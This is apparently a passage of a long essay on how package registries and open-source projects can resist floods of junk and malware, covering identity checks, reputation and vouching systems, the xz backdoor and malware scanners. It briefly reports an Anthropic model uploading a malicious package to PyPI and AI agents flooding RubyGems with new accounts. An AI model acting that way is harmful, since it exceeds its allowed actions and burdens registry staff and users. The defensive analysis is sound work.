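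A registry that checks email addresses relies on email providers to limit how many each person gets, and here the provider itself was running the campaign. Douceur had warned that systems relying on others' identity checks need to keep that dependence in mind. Verification also goes out of date, because an address's domain can expire and the domain's next owner might be able to take over the account. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that the registry had withdrawn its verification of more than 1,800 addresses since early June that year because their domains were expiring.

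Since September 2026, PyPI has used a more precise check, asking an outside service, UserCheck, whether each new email address is disposable. The check also covers throwaway aliases at large providers. If a whole domain is disposable, PyPI's software bans it without waiting for a volunteer. The check let PyPI accept Outlook and Hotmail addresses again in October, after refusing them for 28 months. In about a month, PyPI had blocked 62 domains and refused more than 120 attempts to use disposable addresses at other domains, according to its *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026).

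Honest Outlook users are clearly better off. The check's effect on flooders is less clear, because the figures don't show how many unwanted accounts still got through. An email provider's own security team, with permanent addresses on a respectable domain, might well have passed the check.

### Proving that you are one person

A personhood credential, unlike an email address, is meant to be limited to one per person from each issuer. To publish on a registry that requires one, a developer first goes to an issuer, which could be a government office or a private organisation, and shows evidence of being a real person, such as a tax number or passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before, then issues one, which the developer keeps on a phone.

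When the developer signs up, the phone sends the registry a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that the phone holds a valid credential nobody has yet used at this registry. The proof reveals nothing else, so the registry doesn't learn the developer's name or which credential it was. It records only a pseudonym that works on its site alone. If the developer tries to sign up again, the registry can tell that the credential has already been used there. But even if the issuer and every website pooled their records, they could not use the credential to connect the developer's accounts on different sites.

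Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that no single body decides who counts as a person. This loosens the limit, since a person could get a credential from each issuer. If PyPI had accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, the 254 accounts of June 2025 would have required at least 51 people.

Registries that limit accounts would still need to limit how many packages each account can publish. OpenSourceMalware counted only 60 accounts behind the IndonesianFoods flood, and a determined group could probably find 60 people to pass identity checks. With a limit of ten packages each, those accounts could have published only 600.

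The most obvious objection is that people will rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets people reuse a credential without limit, like the services that solve CAPTCHAs. Limiting reuse on each site makes a rented credential less useful, and issuers can require people to prove regularly that they still hold theirs. But someone who never meant to publish code loses little if renting out their credential gets them banned from npm. With renting, the identity check would in effect become a fee, which a thief would probably pay.

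A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, much as the owner of inbox.ru could create addresses, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Outside audits would help with fake credentials but would do less for someone whose government is the only issuer available.

Some people also can't get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to keep one. Few of them are trying to publish packages, but an open registry should not exclude them. It could let them publish more slowly without a credential, which would fit the paper's suggestion that credentials unlock extra features rather than basic access.

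These systems were also small when the paper came out. Worldcoin, the largest, had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. The paper discloses that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company that led Worldcoin's early development. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. The paper says it endorses no particular system, and it covers the risks fairly thoroughly, but it is a proposal, and no trial on a registry supports it.

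### When a person's agent does the submitting

Proof that a person opened an account doesn't show that they wrote, or even read, what the account publishes. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could sign up with a credential and then hand the account to an AI agent, and that a site that forbids this may have trouble detecting it.

They suggest that people could instead openly link their agents to their credentials. A registry could then count all of a person's agents towards one limit, and suspend that person's right to use agents if they caused trouble. This would help against individuals who submit in bulk. But someone who sent one careless AI-written package a week would stay within any reasonable limit, and a million such people could still overwhelm a registry's reviewers.

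Many of the people who send junk to open-source projects would pass a personhood check, because they are real people using their own accounts. They include bounty hunters, job seekers and beginners who trust a chatbot too much. But the check would at least make bans like curl's last.

On RubyGems, a credential requirement would probably have stopped the flood of May 2026 early, because the agents depended on a constant supply of new accounts. But if an OpenAI employee had linked a credential to the agents, RubyGems would have learned only that some person was behind them, and its staff still wouldn't have known which company to call. When a business runs thousands of agents, a verified company name and contact address would be more useful than anonymous proof that a human is involved. Adler and colleagues also think that sites will sometimes need to know exactly whom an agent works for.

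### Google's test on Android

Google is now trying a much more intrusive check on a huge scale, requiring Android app developers to verify their identity and register their apps even if they don't use Google's store. According to the campaign group Keep Android Open, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide a government document, evidence of the private key used to sign their apps, and a list of their apps.

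The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will begin applying it to those stores worldwide in January 2027 and then, over several months, to every other source of apps. Those other sources include F-Droid, a free software store.

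Google's case for verification rests mainly on one figure. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, writes that Google found over 90 times more malware from "sideloaded" sources (those outside its store) than on Google Play, and that verification will stop criminals from hiding behind anonymity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* describes the figure as a difference in how often apps contain malware. Either way, the figure compares a store that Google polices with everywhere else, so it can't separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of Google's other checks.

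Google plans to block unregistered Android apps, but users will be able to opt out through an awkward process. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that they have to change a setting meant for developers, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Google says the delay is there to disrupt scammers who pressure people into installing malicious apps. Keep Android Open is therefore wrong to say that Google will block unregistered apps on every device "with no opt-out". It also reports that F-Droid calls the plan an "existential threat".

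Google has also created free accounts for students and hobbyists that don't require a government document. Apps from these accounts can reach only 50 devices, up from an earlier limit of 20, which is enough for a family or a class but not for a public app on F-Droid.

F-Droid's objection is still serious. Its apps come from many independent developers, and each app's future on ordinary phones will depend on whether somebody registers it with Google. Some developers will refuse on principle, some have stopped maintaining apps that people still use, and others won't want to give Google their names. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, but it helps only developers who are willing to register. F-Droid hasn't given up, and announced a complete rewrite of its app in September (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading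 crackdown*).

According to Google, registered apps already account for more than 99% of installs. This is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about how most developers would fare, because a few popular apps make up a large share of installs. Thousands of small apps could disappear from ordinary phones without changing the percentage much.

The first stage covers only the seven stores, so it won't show whether the rule reduces malware from the wider web. That evidence can come only after Google extends the rule in 2027. Even then, the result would apply only partly to npm or PyPI, because an Android user can wait a day to install an unusual app, while a programmer's tools may fetch hundreds of packages in a few minutes.

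### The case for pseudonyms

To control a flood, a registry needs to stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts and to keep out people it has banned. Checking government documents can help with both, but the registry then knows who wrote what, though it seldom needs contributors' legal names, and it holds a collection of documents that someone may steal.

Some contributors have good reason to keep their identity private. Someone who writes a tool for getting round censorship could be in danger if a government learned their name. Others may be avoiding a stalker or keeping a hobby separate from their job. Pseudonyms also suit open-source code unusually well, because anyone can read and judge the code without knowing who wrote it, and a contributor can build up years of work under one invented name. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as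 "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

The best argument for requiring legal names is that police can't arrest someone they know only by a pseudonym. The requirement would probably deter some attackers, particularly those in countries whose police would act. But a criminal who steals passwords may also be willing to use a stolen passport, and honest teenagers and dissidents will stay away. For ordinary packages, the requirement would probably exclude too many good contributors for the protection it gives.

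Personhood credentials are appealing partly because they could limit accounts while still allowing pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues worry that without these credentials, institutions under pressure from AI-driven abuse will demand legal identification. Google's policy suggests their concern was justified.

### A genuine origin and a malicious package

Registries increasingly check where a package came from, which is different from checking who published it. With trusted publishing, a project tells the registry which automated build process may release its packages, usually one that runs on GitHub, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived publishing password that someone could steal. The registry can also show the package's provenance, a signed record of where and how the project built it.

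Provenance lets anyone confirm that a package came from a particular public repository, which makes it harder to add code that isn't in that repository. It doesn't show that the repository's code is safe. In August 2026, attackers released a malicious version of an npm package, @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, that stole cloud passwords and keys and republished itself across npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malicious version had valid provenance. If an attacker can get a malicious change into a project's normal build, the resulting package will still have an accurate signed record of how it was built.

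The record is also only as reliable as the link between the registry and the repository. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing identified a repository by its name, which can pass to another owner, rather than by its permanent ID. This left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until GitHub fixed the problem on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

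Provenance records would do little against a flood, because a spammer can build junk from a public repository and get an accurate record for every package. Identity checks at sign-up also don't help much when attackers take over a legitimate package, since its owner would have passed them. Such takeovers accounted for nearly all the downloads in Databricks' study of malicious npm packages.

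## Can reputation and vouching tell whom to trust?

Even a reliable identity check shows only who somebody is. To judge how that person is likely to behave, projects look at the person's record or ask people they already trust. Both methods are harder to use when anyone can open a new account for free.

### Why newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large online community whose members can change their names freely. In each round the members meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the record of past play under each name. After each round a fraction α of the members leave, and newcomers take their places.

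If nobody could change names, members could make cooperation the better choice by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. With free names, a member can cheat, collect the extra 1 and return as an apparent newcomer. To prevent this, a new name has to be worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers must cooperate even though established members sometimes cheat them, and anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again.

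Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a fraction α of the members are new each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of what it would earn under full cooperation. When a tenth are new, the loss is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than requiring dues from newcomers in a large community where a few people are malicious or make mistakes. If members distrusted newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, for example, newcomers would almost always be distrusted, because in a large community somebody cheats or slips up in almost every round. An entry fee could replace the dues, but the best fee may shut out some poorer people and still not deter richer ones from cheating. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single name that could never be replaced, much like the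 personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed 23 years later.

Dues take many forms. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send first. In code projects, newcomers often start with small fixes. The model suggests that dues waste less when they benefit established members than when newcomers merely spend time on low-stakes tasks. A proposal in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) would fit this. Outside contributors would help review and test other people's changes, and projects would count that as contributing.

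The dues must also outweigh what somebody gains from a single betrayal. In the model that gain is only 1, so modest dues are enough. Someone who gets harmful code into widely used software may gain so much that no project could ask honest volunteers for large enough dues.

### Trust that flows from a starting set

A project can't know everyone, but it can ask the people it trusts whom they trust, then ask those people, and so on. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes how to turn their answers into a score. It deals with file-sharing networks, where anyone could offer fake files.

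Each member divides 100% of their trust among the members who have sent them good files. A member's score is the total trust they receive, with trust from high-scoring members counting for more. Since every score depends on the others, a computer starts with a guess and repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

new t = (1 − a) × Cᵀ × old t + a × p

Here t is the list of scores and C is a table of how each member divides their trust. Multiplying by Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns swapped, adds up the trust each member receives. The list p gives starting trust to a few members whom the operator knows to be trustworthy, and a is the weight of that starting trust, between 0 and 1.

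Suppose there are four accounts. Ana and Ben are honest, while X and Y belong to an attacker. Ana gives all her trust to Ben. Ben gives 90% of his to Ana and the other 10% to X, which has fooled him. X and Y give all their trust to each other.

Suppose first that there is no trusted starting set, so a is zero, and that everyone begins with a score of 25%. After one round, Ana has 90% of Ben's score, or 22.5%, and Ben has all of Ana's, or 25%. X has 10% of Ben's score plus all of Y's, or 27.5%, and Y has all of X's, or 25%. The attacker's share, X and Y combined, has risen from 50% to 52.5%. Ben gives a tenth of his score to X every round, and X and Y give nothing back, so they hold about 90% of the total after 30 rounds and almost all of it eventually.

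Now suppose the operator gives all the starting trust to Ana and sets a to 0.2. Ana's score settles at 47.2%, made up of 27.2% from Ben (0.8 × 90% × his 37.7%) and 20% from the operator.

| Account | Final score with no trusted set | Final score with Ana trusted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | almost 0% | 47.2% |
| Ben | almost 0% | 37.7% |
| X and Y together | almost 100% | 15.1% |

If the attacker added a thousand accounts to the ring, its members would still share the same 15.1%, because all of the ring's trust comes through Ben. If X had not fooled Ben, the ring would get nothing.

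Giving every account equal starting trust would not work, because an attacker could create more accounts. Levien (2004) makes this point in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* about the similar method behind Google's search rankings, which an attacker can exploit by creating more pages.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of about a hundred members in which 40% belonged to a ring that sent only fake files. Using the scores reduced the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Honest members' mistakes alone would have made about 5% of downloads fake. In a separate simulation, attackers did better by sending genuine files half the time, and 28% of downloads were fake. The method also fails if a member of the ring gets into the trusted set.

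Scores like these make it hard for newcomers to get started. When the simulated members always downloaded from whoever had the highest score, one member ended up with nearly all the requests. Kamvar and colleagues therefore sent 10% of requests to members with a score of zero. A project could likewise set aside a tenth of its reviewing time for newcomers. But the researchers warned that an attacker with thousands of new accounts could fill that tenth and leave honest newcomers almost no chance. They suggested CAPTCHAs as a remedy, but these would help much less today.

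### Advogato's limit

Levien tried a stricter rule on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and only those the system accepted could post articles.

Each member could pass on only a limited amount of trust, which depended on how many certifications separated them from a fixed, trusted starting point. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives the limits as 800 places for the starting point, 200 for members one or two certifications away and 50 for members three away. Each accepted member took up one place and could pass on the rest.

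If an attacker fools one member who has 50 places, at most 49 of the attacker's accounts can get in, however many the attacker has created. Fooling ten such members lets in at most 490. Levien accepts that the rule can't keep out every bad account and aims only to limit their number.

In the blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman described a gap in the proof. An attack can increase the number of places that fooled members have, so the true limit may be far higher than it looks before the attack. A reader objected that this assumed too much control over the fooled members, but conceded after Ruderman replied.

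Carelessness was a more ordinary problem. Somebody opened a fake account called "rms", the initials by which programmers know Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. 288 members certified it as a Master, including one who was fairly sure it did not belong to Stallman.

Levien reported that Advogato had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling. This is encouraging, but Levien built the site, and a forum of that size may not have been worth attacking.

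### Account age and merged pull requests

GitHub now offers projects much simpler ways to favour people they know. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes how a project can turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people it has given special access. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) describes how a project can instead limit how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once and exempt people it trusts. Since 28 October, according to Chiang, projects have also been able to exempt people automatically if their accounts are old enough or if the project has already merged enough of their pull requests.

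Account age is easy to check, but anyone can open an account and wait. A minimum age helps mainly against floods that depend on new accounts, like the one on RubyGems.

A merged pull request is better evidence, because a maintainer has looked at the work and accepted it. GitHub's exemption counts only merges in the same project, so nobody can earn it by approving their own changes in another project.

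AI is making this evidence weaker too. The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That figure covers all of GitHub, so it doesn't show what share of strangers' contributions to open-source projects comes from agents. But ten merged fixes may now show only that someone has a good coding agent. That may not bother a maintainer who just wants the bugs fixed, but it matters more when the maintainer is deciding whether to give that person control over part of the project.

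### Vouching for strangers

Another option is to require a personal recommendation, as arXiv does when it asks some new authors to find an endorser. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this, *Vouch*, in February 2026. He argues that projects can no longer rely on the effort of contributing to filter out poor work, so they should say explicitly whom they trust (Hashimoto, 2026).

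A project using Vouch keeps a text file of approved usernames. When somebody opens a pull request, software looks for their name in the file and can close the request if it isn't there. A collaborator can approve a newcomer by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block someone by writing "denounce". Each project decides what earns a vouch and which activities require one.

Ghostty was already using Vouch when Hashimoto released it, and he called the system experimental. By mid-February about 3,000 GitHub users had starred the tool, which shows interest but not how many projects had adopted it. Hashimoto's documentation includes no figures for how much junk it stops.

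Within a single project, Vouch should be very hard for a ring of false accounts to exploit, because by default only collaborators can vouch, so newcomers can't approve one another. But a maintainer has to learn something about a stranger before vouching for them, which takes some of the attention Vouch is meant to save.

Projects can also import one another's lists, so a contributor who has earned a place on one doesn't have to start again elsewhere. But if twenty projects share their lists, a single maintainer can carelessly admit someone to all of them, or get someone blocked from all of them out of spite. Vouch has no equivalent of Advogato's limit on how many people a member can let in. But a vouch need only allow someone to submit work, which a maintainer still has to review.

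### Stars for sale

Other people soon began turning Vouch's lists into scores. In *Show HN*, rosslazer announced an index that collects the lists from across GitHub and gives more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The programmer's next step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically.

This weighting is flawed because stars can be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues looked for accounts that starred projects in suspicious patterns, and found that many of the suspect stars had gone to short-lived projects that spread malware. A star from a new account counts as much as one from a respected programmer, so a star count has the same weakness as giving every account equal starting trust. The IndonesianFoods publishers used a similar trick when they made their npm packages depend on one another.

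People can manufacture contribution histories too. So far, the only evidence that some do so to prepare attacks, rather than to pad a CV, is the suspicion of one person quoted by Afroz and colleagues. GitHub is exploring ways to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once. This might expose someone building a record quickly but would probably miss a patient attacker.

### Two years of good work at xz

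The best-known patient attacker used the name Jia Tan and contributed to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. Over about two years, the overstretched maintainer came to rely on Jia Tan and handed over more and more control. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a backdoor that could have given attackers access to a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins had become slightly slower and found the backdoor before most systems had installed it.

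None of the methods described so far would have stopped Jia Tan, who had an old account and many real, accepted changes. The maintainer would gladly have vouched for such a helpful contributor, and EigenTrust would have given Jia Tan a high score. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust doesn't address someone who sends one infected file among a hundred good ones.

Jia Tan spent two years doing useful work, which Friedman and Resnick would call dues, for a chance at a far larger gain. AI agents may reduce the effort this takes, because one attacker could use them to do useful work for many projects at once.

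Chiang concludes that limits on newcomers reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. Besides xz, Chiang points to Shai-Hulud, a worm whose malicious releases also came from trusted developers' accounts. Chiang thinks projects lack the capacity to review changes and proper control over who can do what. This seems right for attacks of this kind. A good reputation is a sensible reason to read someone's pull request first, but it doesn't justify skipping review or letting one person publish a release alone.

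### Making people answer for their vouches

People might vouch more carefully if they shared the blame when a newcomer behaved badly. Advogato showed publicly who had certified whom, and Ruderman thought this put useful pressure on members to choose well, though it might also press them to certify their friends. Ruderman also reports that Google was believed to lower the ranking of sites that linked to known spam, which gave site owners a reason to watch their links.

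A project could go further and take away a member's right to vouch after one or two bad choices. This would discourage members from approving strangers as a casual favour, and it should also limit how much junk a careless member can let in.

But the penalty can easily be too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good newcomer would save a member ten hours of work, while the member would lose standing worth 90 hours by vouching for a bad one. The member should vouch only if the chance that the newcomer is bad is below 10%, since at 10% the expected gain (0.9 × 10 hours) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 90 hours). Few maintainers could be that sure about a stranger, so they would vouch for people they already knew, and a capable newcomer with no contacts would be left out.

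Penalties also deter only people with something to lose. An attacker doesn't mind if a throwaway account loses its right to vouch, so that right has to start with a trusted set of participants, as in EigenTrust and Advogato. In the xz backdoor case, a penalty would have fallen on a maintainer who had seen two years of good work from the attacker and had no obvious reason to refuse to vouch for them.

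## Can software detect malicious or AI-generated submissions?

A project that knows too little about a submitter can still examine the submission. Software can look for signs that it is harmful or for signs that AI wrote it, which are separate questions. The package that Anthropic's model uploaded to PyPI was both malicious and AI-written, while the IndonesianFoods packages were probably neither.

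### Four ways to look for harm

Malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. For example, a command that runs during installation may compile code or give a stranger control of the machine. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, describe this as a gap between what code can do and what its author intends. They tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages, and traced much of the difference in performance to how each detector handled that gap.

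The simplest detectors use hand-written rules, such as flagging any package that runs a script during installation. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but broad ones flag many harmless packages and narrow ones miss malware. In one test, a version of the tool Packj caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 86% of the harmless ones. A stricter tool, GENIE, was almost always right when it flagged a package but missed more than half the malware. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the software company Datadog, did best of the rule-based tools, catching 90% of the malware and flagging about 2.5% of the harmless packages. The test may favour GuardDog slightly, because the researchers used it to help find suspicious code when they checked which packages were malicious.

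A second method is to run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the package does. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the code, but only if it occurs during the test. Some malware stays inactive when it seems to be under observation, and some acts only when another program uses it. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of 2,961 malicious Python packages had one of these features. When a language model judged packages using only an ordinary sandbox's records, it caught 45% of the malware, and half its alerts were wrong. Half the packages in the test were malicious, so random guessing would have done about as well.

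Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples, as Bayesian spam filters do, but they mostly count features of the code, such as network calls and unreadable strings. They tend to miss malware that differs from their examples. In the npm test, one classifier detected 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023. According to Guo and colleagues, malware had become simpler and so looked more like ordinary code.

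Language models can check whether a package's code does what the package is supposed to do, so they can detect harmful behaviour that no rule describes. But they can flag odd or careless code as malicious, can't process very large files in one go, and can give different answers from one run to the next.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Nearly everything uploaded to a registry is free of malware, so a scanner with a low false-positive rate can still raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a share b of submissions is malicious (the base rate). If a scanner flags a share r of the malicious submissions and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its alerts that are right is:

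(r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran a trained classifier on 91,949 PyPI releases from 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were malicious, or about one in 425. They tuned the classifier to flag at most 0.1% of harmless releases. At that setting, it found about 2.5 malicious releases a day and raised about 2.2 false alarms a day, so just over half its alerts were correct.

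The researchers also report what would have happened at looser settings. The table's last two columns extend their results to a flood in which harmless uploads grow tenfold while the number of malicious ones stays the same.

| Maximum false-positive rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms a day | Alerts that are right | False alarms a day in the flood | Alerts that are right in the flood |
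|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 | 2.2 | 53% | 22 | 10% |
| 1% | 180 | 21 | 19% | 211 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 196 | 247 | 2.1% | 2,474 | 0.2% |

The strictest setting catches 92 of the 216 malicious releases. Loosening it to 1% catches nearly twice as many, with about 19 more false alarms a day. Loosening it further to 10% is much less worthwhile, because each extra malicious release caught brings more than 500 extra false alarms.

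A flood of harmless junk therefore makes malware harder to find, even if the scanner is as accurate as before. At the strictest setting, the share of alerts that are correct falls from about half to a tenth. Restoring it to half would require a false-positive rate ten times lower.

The calculation assumes that junk sets off the scanner as often as ordinary packages do, but junk may set it off more often. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a similar test in which a classifier flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, 113 of which were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demos uploaded as tests and six were pranks. Identical junk is easier to handle, because if a scanner flags thousands of copies of one package, staff can review a single copy and treat the rest the same way.

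Results on real uploads also tend to be worse than results in the laboratory. At the 1% setting, an earlier version of Montaruli and colleagues' classifier caught about 95% of malware in a standard test set but only 69% in live PyPI uploads. Even the 69% may be too high, because the researchers counted a release as malicious only if a public database listed it or if they confirmed it after one of their detectors flagged it. Malware that the database and the detectors all missed was counted as harmless.

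### What registry staff can tolerate

PyPI introduced a rule-based malware scanner in 2020 and switched it off two years later because it raised too many false alarms. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic about what would work better. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, with about a minute for each. The interviewees considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high. The researchers concluded that a scanner should wrongly flag at most 0.001% of harmless releases, and fewer still if it blocks releases before publication.

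In tests, the PyPI scanner and two other rule-based tools flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, depending on the tool and which files it scanned. When they scanned every Python file in a package, all three flagged popular harmless packages more often than malicious ones.

Montaruli and colleagues' classifier would produce about 33 alerts a week, which would take staff 33 minutes to review and exceed the 20-minute budget. Montaruli and colleagues argue that it fits the budget because the false alarms would take only about 15 minutes, but staff can't tell which alerts are false without looking at all of them. In the tenfold flood, reviewing the alerts would take nearly three hours a week at the 0.1% setting and 25 hours at the 1% setting.

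The interviewees' standard is stricter than their available time requires. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week in 2022, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have meant only two false alarms a week. But if a scanner blocks releases, a false alarm can also stop a legitimate author from publishing a fix, and the registry then needs an appeals process. The interviewees also didn't want alerts they had to answer in the middle of the night.

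Their budget is probably also out of date, since PyPI now has paid security staff and handled about 38 malware reports a week in 2025. Another 33 alerts a week would add a lot of work, but no longer an unreasonable amount, and some would concern packages people had already reported.

PyPI relied on outside security companies and researchers for much of this work. They scanned the registry, sorted through their own false alarms and reported what was left, largely in return for publicity. This left the work of checking many false positives to people who were willing to do it. The interviewees were also fairly relaxed about missed malware, because many malicious packages get almost no downloads. They mainly wanted to clear out frequent, low-effort attacks.

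A company that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a much looser setting. Montaruli and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company relied on. At the 10% setting, it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, about one a day. None of the releases was malicious, so the test can't show how many attacks the classifier would have caught.

### Language models as scanners

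How a scanner uses a language model can matter more than which model it uses. In the npm comparison, two scanners used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. One, a reconstruction of a published design called SocketAI, prompted the model to judge the code and then challenge its conclusion. It caught 44% of the malware. The other, IntelGuard, first looked up similar code from known attacks and gave it to the model for comparison. It caught 94% and had the best balance of any single tool in the test.

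IntelGuard may have had an advantage in the comparison because five of the researchers who ran it had helped develop IntelGuard (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*). IntelGuard also draws its examples from reports on packages in the OSV database. Some of the test malware came from the same database, so IntelGuard may already have had reports on it. When its developers ran it on PyPI from July to September 2025, it flagged 54 packages that nobody had reported, but PyPI had confirmed and removed only 24 of them when the paper was written.

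*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) splits malware detection among several AI agents. One plans the investigation, and the others decode hidden text or look up suspicious web addresses. In a test on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones chosen at random from recent PyPI uploads, it caught 98.4% of the malware on the first attempt and raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.08%. In both false alarms, the agents mistook insecure code for malicious code. Three security professionals who read a sample of its reports found it too cautious about a harmless package.

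Malware was far more common in all these tests than it is on a registry, which makes a scanner's alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. The table applies each scanner's error rates to a registry where one release in 425 is malicious, as in the PyPI study.

| Scanner and test | Malicious share of test set | Alerts that were right | Alerts that would be right at one in 425 |
|---|---|---|---|
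| GuardDog, in Guo and colleagues | 47% | 97.0% | 8% |
| IntelGuard, in Guo and colleagues | 47% | 98.2% | 13% |
| CHASE, in Toda and Mori | 17% | 99.6% | 74% |

The first two rows are probably too pessimistic because the harmless packages in that test were popular ones, which have more code and set off more false alarms than a typical upload. For example, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built wrongly flagged about 0.9% of popular packages in their main test, but only ten of the roughly 50,000 packages (0.02%) in a 90-day trial on PyPI. The figure for CHASE is imprecise because it is based on only two false alarms.

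Smaller tests are even harder to interpret. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models using several kinds of instructions. The models' average F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 out of 1. In about half of the set-ups, most alerts were wrong. One model went from 0 to a perfect score when the researchers changed only its randomness setting. But this part of the study used only ten malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so each missed malicious file lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points. The researchers recommend using language models to select packages for human review rather than to give verdicts. Most of the models were fairly small and free for anyone to download, so the results are weak evidence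 about the strongest models of late 2026.

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 512 unusually large npm files, about a third of them malicious. The researchers all have ties to Socket, which sells package scanning. Given a single instruction and the original file, the models missed 34% to 37% of the malicious files, mostly because about 30% of all the files were too large for them to read. Two of the models raised no false alarms on the 346 harmless files. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags nearly 0.9% of harmless files would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 346. At npm's volume, that rate would produce about 260 false alarms a day.

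### What scanning costs

In the npm comparison, GuardDog took about 2.6 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146. At those speeds, one copy of GuardDog could roughly keep up with npm's 30,000 packages a day, while SocketAI would need about 50 copies running at once.

However, neither time nor money rules out the slower methods. Wang and colleagues' sandbox tool takes about 75 seconds per package, so a single machine could have checked their 90 days of PyPI uploads in 44 days. In the *CASHEWS* tests, reading all 512 large files once cost between $1.63 and $6.26 in total, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, reading one such file from each of npm's daily packages would cost about $370 a day. Many packages contain several files, but most files are much smaller than these. GitHub can easily afford $370 a day, but a registry run by volunteers might not be able to.

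Human attention is harder to get than computing time, so it makes sense to use slow scanners to reduce the number of alerts that reach people. Toda and Mori suggest running a fast scanner first, sending only suspicious packages to CHASE, and leaving the final decision to people. If PyPI used the classifier from *One Detector Fits All* at its 10% setting, the classifier would pass on about 250 releases a day, including 91% of the malicious ones. CHASE takes under 30 seconds per package when it runs ten analyses at once, so it could check these in about two hours on one server.

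If the two scanners' errors were independent, staff would see one false alarm every five days, and the pair would catch 89% of the malware. In the tenfold flood, CHASE would need about 21 hours a day, and false alarms would rise to two a day. The pair would do far better than the classifier at its strictest setting, which misses most malware, or at its loosest, which produces more alerts than staff can handle.

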